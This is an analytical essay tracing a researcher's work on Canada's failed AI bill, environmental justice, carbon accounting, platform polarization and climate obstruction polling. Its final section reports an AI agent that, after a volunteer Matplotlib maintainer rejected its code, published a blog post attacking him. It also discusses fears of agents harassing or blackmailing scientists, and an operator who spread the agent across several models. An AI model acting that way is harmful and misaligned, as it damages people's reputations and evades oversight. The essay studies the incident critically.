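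The bill did not ban any particular use of AI. A company could sell software to identify strangers in a crowd as long as it managed the risks. The article called for explicit bans, rules on biometric information and strong default protection for under-18s. The report was more specific about the bans. It recommended prohibiting automated identification of people by their faces, especially in public, with very few exceptions. It also recommended prohibiting systems that exploit children or disabled people, and government "social scoring" (rating people on their behaviour and treating them worse as a result).

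The report also proposed two rights that the article left out: to object to the automated processing of one's data, and to appeal a decision made with an algorithm. Under the bill's privacy part, a person denied a loan by software could have asked for an explanation, but this would not have required anyone to reconsider the decision. The report left open who would hear the appeals.

Both publications held up the European Union's AI Act, then still a draft, as a better model. According to Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*, the final version entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans social scoring and the exploitation of vulnerable people. Police may not use live facial recognition in public places except for purposes such as finding abduction victims or stopping an imminent attack, and even then they normally need prior authorization. The article did not mention any exceptions,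 although the draft already had some.

The final Act's exemptions also make it weaker than the article suggested. Solomun and Tessono wrote that it exempted only military systems, but it now exempts those used exclusively for national security as well. It goes further, however, on two of Solomun's older concerns. It bans predicting that someone will commit a crime purely from a profile or personality traits, and building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately copying photographs from the internet.

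### Amend it or start again

Others wanted to get rid of the bill instead of repairing it through "significant rewriting". Ana Brandusescu and Renée Sieber, both at McGill, told Hemmadi in 2023 that the government should drop AIDA and write a new law covering monopolies and workers' rights. The University of Ottawa law professor Teresa Scassa said there was "no prize" for regulating first and proposed a national conversation instead. In September 2023, 45 organisations and experts asked Champagne to take AIDA out of Bill C-27 so it could get proper attention.

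Tessono later took a harder position, joining OpenMedia and others in calling the act "fundamentally broken" and asking for it to be split off and redrafted. Solomun is not among the signatories. In spring 2024, several rights groups called for the bill's withdrawal, weeks after the government budgeted $5.1 million to enforce it, according to Future of Good's *Human and civil rights groups call for withdrawal of Canada's AI legislation* (2024).

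Not everyone in industry opposed the act. Alexandre Shee, an executive at a multinational AI company, urged the committee to pass it with significant amendments. He wanted it to cover the collection and labelling of data, which he considered a key part of the supply chain.

Solomun took part in an October 2023 roundtable on AIDA with more than 30 people, which led to the submission by the Dais and the Centre. Participants raised the energy and resources that data centres use, and the use of AI to spread climate disinformation. Solomun researches both subjects, but the submission does not record who raised them. It also states that taking part did not mean endorsing its contents, so its recommendations cannot be attributed to her.

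The six-author report reached the committee. The Women's Legal Education and Action Fund cited it on government use of AI, and the technology law clinic CIPPIC cited it when asking for an independent regulator. The journalist Erica Ifill, whose criticism the report had drawn on, described the commissioner to MPs in nearly the same words as the report, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. This shows that people involved in the debate read and used the report, but it is much weaker evidence that the report led to the amendments, since many others had asked for similar changes.

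### The bill's death and what followed

MPs approved Bill C-27 at second reading in April 2023, and the industry committee held 34 meetings on it in the year beginning that September, according to the Parliament of Canada's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* (2022). The bill was still in committee on 6 January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign and the parliamentary session ended. All unfinished government bills, including C-27, lapsed.

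Brandusescu and Sieber blame AIDA's fatal delay on the bill's faults. They argue that the industry department should not have tried to both promote and regulate AI, and that it consulted too little and ignored workers. They want any future act to hold both government and business accountable, protect workers' data rights and involve the public at every stage. The faults they identify plausibly explain the bill's slow progress in committee, but it died because of a political crisis that had nothing to do with AI, and a better draft might have died too.

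The next government was less interested in a general AI law. Evan Solomon became Canada's first AI minister in May 2025. That September he appointed an AI Strategy Task Force, which included Taylor Owen, and gave it a month to gather ideas. In an interview, *Minister Evan Solomon on why Ottawa wants Canadians to adopt AI* (Nichols, 2026), Solomon described AI as a foundational technology and argued that Canada needed its own digital services.

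In June 2026, the government published its AI strategy and introduced separate bills on online safety and privacy (Karadeglija, *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies*, 2026). The online safety bill, C-34, would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and have a protocol for users at risk of suicide or violence (The Canadian Press, *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'*, 2026). Like AIDA, the bill would leave much of the detail to be settled later.

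The privacy bill, C-36, would recognise privacy as a fundamental right and set higher standards for handling children's data, according to *Ottawa introduces privacy bill covering children's data, right to request deletion* (The Canadian Press, 2026). Solomun and Tessono had asked in 2022 for stronger protection of children's data. The government also plans a single regulator for online safety and privacy, according to *How the federal government's proposed digital regulator would work* (Global News, 2026). The six-author report had similarly suggested a single tribunal for privacy and AI.

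As of December 2026, Canada still appears to have no general AI law. Bill C-34 would not require employers or banks to check their software for bias, though AIDA might have.

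## 2021–2026: environmental justice, climate disinformation and AI agents

AIDA's definition of harm left out damage to the environment, which Solomun had been writing about since before the bill existed. In October 2021 she and Rachel Bergmann, a former research assistant at Microsoft Research, published an essay with the AI Now Institute, a New York group that studies the social effects of AI.

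### Who lives beside the infrastructure

In *From Tech to Justice*, Bergmann and Solomun criticised research on "sustainable AI" as too narrow. Sustainability usually has an economic and a social side as well as an environmental one. They found that AI researchers mostly kept to the environmental side and to what they could measure, such as energy use, carbon and the efficiency of buildings and supply chains, none of which shows who lives next to the pollution.

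Their alternative was environmental justice, which concerns who bears environmental harm and who decides about it. Indigenous people, Black people and other people of colour led the movement in the United States, because their communities had a disproportionate share of hazards such as waste sites.

Their main example came from southern California, where heavy truck traffic, much of it serving warehouses, pollutes the air in "diesel death zones". In the 1970s, women living near the Stringfellow Acid Pits, a toxic waste site, founded the Center for Community Action and Environmental Justice and shut the site down. The group organised people by where they lived, whether or not they owned land, which helped it work across race and class. By 2021 it was fighting the expansion of an Amazon airport hub. Its members treated jobs and pollution as one issue because people who work in the warehouses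 may also breathe the exhaust.

A company-wide figure can hide local effects. In a made-up example, a delivery firm sends 500 trucks a day past each of two neighbourhoods. New routing software cuts the total from 1,000 to 900 but sends 800 of them past the first neighbourhood. If the trips are equally long, the firm burns 10% less diesel and can call itself greener, while the first neighbourhood gets 60% more trucks.

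Bergmann and Solomun suggested several remedies:

- Companies would have to carry out environmental justice assessments developed by the people affected, and use existing tools for assessing racial impact.
- Communities near AI developments would demand benefits agreements, which are contracts that typically promise things like local jobs or cleaner vehicles.
- Employees would file resolutions asking companies such as Amazon to acknowledge and reduce the harm they do to communities of colour.
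- Researchers would study environmental racism in the infrastructure behind AI.

An obvious objection is that nobody can cut emissions without measuring them. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever it is emitted, so total emissions are the right figure for the climate, and a benefits agreement could leave them unchanged. Bergmann and Solomun accepted part of this, calling the reduction of wasted energy "extremely important". Their argument is stronger as a call for different measurements than as a criticism of measuring, because the extra trucks in the example would be noticed only if someone counted them on each road. They did not discuss what to do when the two aims conflict, for example when the site with the cleanest electricity is beside a town whose residents do not want a data centre.

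They also understated how much had been done. They wrote that FAccT, a leading conference on fairness in AI, had only one paper mentioning sustainability, climate or environmental impact. But at FAccT that year, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors had presented a widely read paper on large language models that discussed the models' environmental harms and who would suffer them.

Researchers at the University of British Columbia have since taken up the subject more directly. The UBC Centre for Climate Justice's *AI and the Future of Extractive Politics* describes their research programme on the effects of the data centre boom, including mining for chip materials and water and energy use. The researchers say the industry is growing faster than anyone can study or regulate it.

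### Carbon tracking and net zero

In a 2023 brief from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, *Carbon Tracking Platforms and the Problem of Net-Zero*, Solomun called for more measurement, provided that outsiders could check it. A company reaches net zero when it has cut its emissions and offset or removed the rest. Amazon had promised to reach it by 2040, and Meta by 2030 across its whole supply chain. Other firms had begun selling software that tracks clients' carbon emissions.

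Such figures depend heavily on accounting rules. Suppose a data centre uses 100 million kilowatt-hours a year from a grid that emits 0.4 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. Its electricity use then accounts for 40,000 tonnes of emissions a year. If the owner buys certificates for the same amount of wind power generated elsewhere, common accounting rules also let it report zero for that electricity. A company can report either figure honestly, but readers need to know which one it is using, and proprietary software can make that hard to find out.

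Solomun wanted mandatory disclosure, common standards, independent audits and public oversight of these systems, with affected communities helping to design them. As with AIDA's audits, she did not want companies to control the checks on themselves. She also argued that technology companies were starting to govern climate action much as they govern speech, through their advertising policies, carbon data and the infrastructure they build.

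She cited a NewClimate Institute evaluation that found many businesses claiming net zero fell short of the Paris climate agreement. The finding is a good reason to distrust the claims, but it does not show that tracking software is to blame. Software built to a public standard might make exaggeration harder.

### Polarization and platform design

The brief also accused platforms of profiting from climate disinformation. In *Polarization as the Technological Goal* (2023), Solomun interviewed the media scholar Wendy Hui Kyong Chun about why such material spreads. The title repeats a claim Chun made in her book *Discriminating Data* (2021).

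A platform rarely has enough data on one person to predict what they will like, so it bases its recommendations on the behaviour of people it classes as similar. Someone who watches one video attacking carbon taxes may then get recommendations for whatever that video's other viewers watched next. Chun said this makes segregation the default, and that polarization is therefore "a technical goal not an error".

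The underlying assumption is homophily, the idea that similar people form ties with each other. Chun traced the term to a study of friendships in two American housing projects after the Second World War. The researchers left Black residents out of part of the analysis because too few of them opposed mixed housing. One of the main results, about friendships among white residents who opposed it, rested on fewer than 15 friendships. Chun objected that a heavily qualified finding was later used to justify treating homophily as natural.

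Solomun mostly asked the questions, but she added that people "depoliticize" disinformation when they treat it as purely a technology or media problem. She said successful campaigns draw on old myths about inequality. She and the historian Heidi Tworek took a similar line that year in *Beyond Technology* (2023). They argued that corrections and fact-checks can keep a debunked story in circulation, and that policy also has to deal with the politics behind it.

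"Goal" is probably too strong a word. Platforms deliberately group people with similar tastes, but they can make money from gardeners and motorcyclists without the two groups hating each other. Any hostility may be a side effect that the company knows about and tolerates. That would still be a serious charge, and it is easier to support.

The effect on users' attitudes also seems smaller than Chun's argument suggests. During the 2020 US election, Brendan Nyhan and other researchers ran an experiment with more than 23,000 Facebook users, cutting the content users saw from like-minded sources by about a third. They found no measurable change in users' political attitudes, including hostility to the other party. The experiment lasted only three months, in a country that was already deeply divided, so it could not show what years of social media had done. But it suggests that changing the feed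 would not quickly undo polarization.

The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy published a dissenting essay in the same series, *Echo chambers and filter bubbles don't reflect our media environment*, by Elizabeth Dubois and Guillermo Renna. Part of the disagreement may be about definitions. In *Destructive polarization in digital communication contexts*, Esau, Choucair and colleagues (2025) warn that researchers often conflate different kinds of polarization. For example, people can read different news without coming to dislike each other more.

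In *A review and provocation*, Daniel Kreiss and Shannon McGregor object to the focus on polarization itself, arguing that it looks like the central threat to democracy only to someone who ignores inequality. Their argument is close to Solomun's remarks in the interview, and it doesn't quite fit the title.

### Climate obstruction in Canada

Solomun then led *Climate Obstruction* (2025), a study of how far Canadians accept the arguments used against climate policy, and is the first of its ten authors. The study focuses mainly on "climate delay", meaning arguments that accept climate change but play down its urgency or cast doubt on the solutions. It also describes how oil became part of Canadian identity and who promotes it, from industry associations to the Alberta government's $30 million Canadian Energy Centre.

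The polling firm Abacus surveyed 2,119 Canadian citizens between 4 and 12 January 2024. The researchers used quotas and weights to match the population by age, gender and region, and removed people who rushed through the questions. They took four common arguments from earlier monitoring of social media around the 2021 UN climate conference and added a fifth about Indigenous involvement in oil and gas.

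| Argument | What it claims | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Hypocrisy and elitism | People pushing for climate action are rich hypocrites | 67% |
| "Ethical" oil | Canada's oil is more ethical than oil from countries with poor human rights records | 54% |
| "Absolutionism" | Others bear more responsibility, so Canada need not act | 53% |
| Unreliable renewables | Renewable energy and electric vehicles do not work well enough | 41% |
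| Indigenous involvement | Oil and gas empower Indigenous communities economically | 40% |

The 53% figure is unreliable. In the summary, it is the share of people who agreed that others should act, but in the body of the study it is the share who thought governments, not international actors, should be responsible for addressing climate change, which is nearly the opposite.

The 67% is easy to misread because it measures agreement with a statement that climate delegates often use their wealth in ways that make the crisis worse, such as taking private jets to COP27. Some delegates did fly by private jet, and a person can resent that and still want strict climate policy. Solomun and colleagues acknowledged that delay arguments often use real facts, but still counted agreement as a sign of "susceptibility". This makes disinformation look more successful than the answers can show. The 40% has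 the same problem, because some Indigenous organisations support the industry for economic reasons.

Other answers suggest that these arguments have had a limited effect on which policies people support. Almost all respondents were likely to support public investment in renewables, including many who must have doubted that renewables were reliable. More than half supported a cap on oil and gas emissions. Support for the carbon tax was lower, at 45%, and Conservatives were over three times as likely as Liberals or New Democrats to oppose it. About 38% of respondents said they were financially worse off than a year earlier, but support for climate measures hardly varied with their finances. This counts against the authors' suggestion that delay arguments work by exploiting economic hardship.

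They also found an "impact gap". While 74% of respondents agreed that climate change is real, fewer than half thought it was affecting them now. The authors suggested that people associate climate change with disasters elsewhere and overlook gradual changes at home, though the survey did not establish this as the reason.

They recommended changing the online advertising model, making algorithms more transparent, giving outsiders access to platforms' data and cracking down on greenwashing (misleading claims about a product's or company's environmental record). These were policy directions rather than detailed rules. The survey could provide little evidence for them because it did not measure what people had seen online.

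The original plan might have provided that evidence. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Tracking the State of Climate Disinformation in Canada* (2023), the team promised more than 3,000 respondents and social media data. The published case against platforms relies instead on other groups' work, such as the campaign group Avaaz's finding that Facebook failed to label 88% of climate-denying posts as misinformation during the 2021 conference.

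Canada has since moved away from one of the recommendations. According to Re.Climate's *Climate Disinformation*, the federal government used its budget to roll back parts of its greenwashing law. Re.Climate, a climate communication centre at Carleton University, used the McGill study to argue that this was a mistake. Solomun wrote her next piece on climate disinformation with Chris Russill, one of Re.Climate's academic directors.

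### The agent that attacked a volunteer

In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the charting software Matplotlib, rejected code from the GitHub account crabby-rathbun. Willison (2026) noted in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the account appeared to run on OpenClaw, a program for operating AI agents. The project required a human to be involved in new contributions, and Shambaugh had set this task aside for beginners. The agent responded with a blog post accusing him of prejudice and of "protecting his little fiefdom" out of insecurity.

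In *The end of accountability* (2026), Russill and Solomun argued that earlier climate disinformation could be traced to a person, a network or an institution. They said someone could be held responsible even when activists used chatbots to flood municipal officials with false and threatening messages. With autonomous agents, they wrote, "that traceability is about to disappear". They expected agents to profile and harass climate scientists and policymakers, perhaps with threats or blackmail, but gave no example of an agent that had done so.

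They overstated how well the older system worked. *Climate Obstruction* had described oil companies creating fake grassroots campaigns online, meant to hide who is behind them. Agents make such campaigns cheaper and may add a new problem, because the person who set up an agent can plausibly say they never ordered the attack.

They also made the attack sound more persuasive than it was. They reported that about a quarter of online comments sided with the agent even after Shambaugh had published a detailed response. But in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh was describing only the comments he had seen, and he added that people generally sided with the agent when they had followed a link to its blog, not when they had read his account.

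The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. Russill and Solomun's article appeared later but did not mention this. The operator called the project a "social experiment" to test whether an agent could contribute to scientific software, and denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. They had supervised the agent very little, sending replies such as "you respond, dont ask me".

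Russill and Solomun stated as fact that no human had told the agent to do it. Shambaugh was less certain, putting the odds at 75% that the agent had acted on its own, 20% that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a human had been posing as an agent. The operator's account could not be verified, and the operator left the agent running for six days after the post.

Their worry about accountability still holds up fairly well. The operator never gave a name, and switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. But a person was responsible all along, and GitHub and the model companies may have held records that a court could demand. This suggests that agents make people harder to trace, but not impossible to trace.

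The article suggested that Canada consider whether, and how, agents in public spaces should have to identify themselves as non-human. A label would have done little in this case because the account already identified itself as an OpenClaw agent, which was why Shambaugh turned down its code. He needed to know who was running it. Requiring each agent to have a registered operator would address that more directly, although people planning harassment would have a strong incentive to ignore the rule.

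Russill and Solomun were also unhappy with the word "misalignment", which many people had used for the incident. They defined it as an agent acting in ways its operator did not intend or instruct. They thought the more important question was whose interests such systems protect, and at whose expense.

That question has only a partial answer here. The operator got an experiment, while Shambaugh, who had never agreed to take part, lost time and suffered harm to his reputation. But the attack did not obviously serve anyone's interests, and asking about interests does not explain why it happened.

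A file describing the agent's personality called it a "scientific programming God" and told it not to "stand down", but also included the rule "Don't be an asshole". Shambaugh found no sign of the usual tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. He thought it most likely that the operator had written some of the file and the agent had added to it. Getting a system to follow the intended meaning of such instructions is a technical problem that would remain even if everyone agreed on whose interests the system should serve.

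The question of interests matters more in the cases Russill and Solomun feared. If an oil lobbyist told an agent to smear a climate scientist and it obeyed, the agent would not be misaligned by their definition. Many alignment researchers use a broader definition, under which a model should also refuse to do serious harm. Shambaugh wrote that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to produce such an attack if someone asked through their websites. That would help protect the scientist, unless the lobbyist found another model that would write it.
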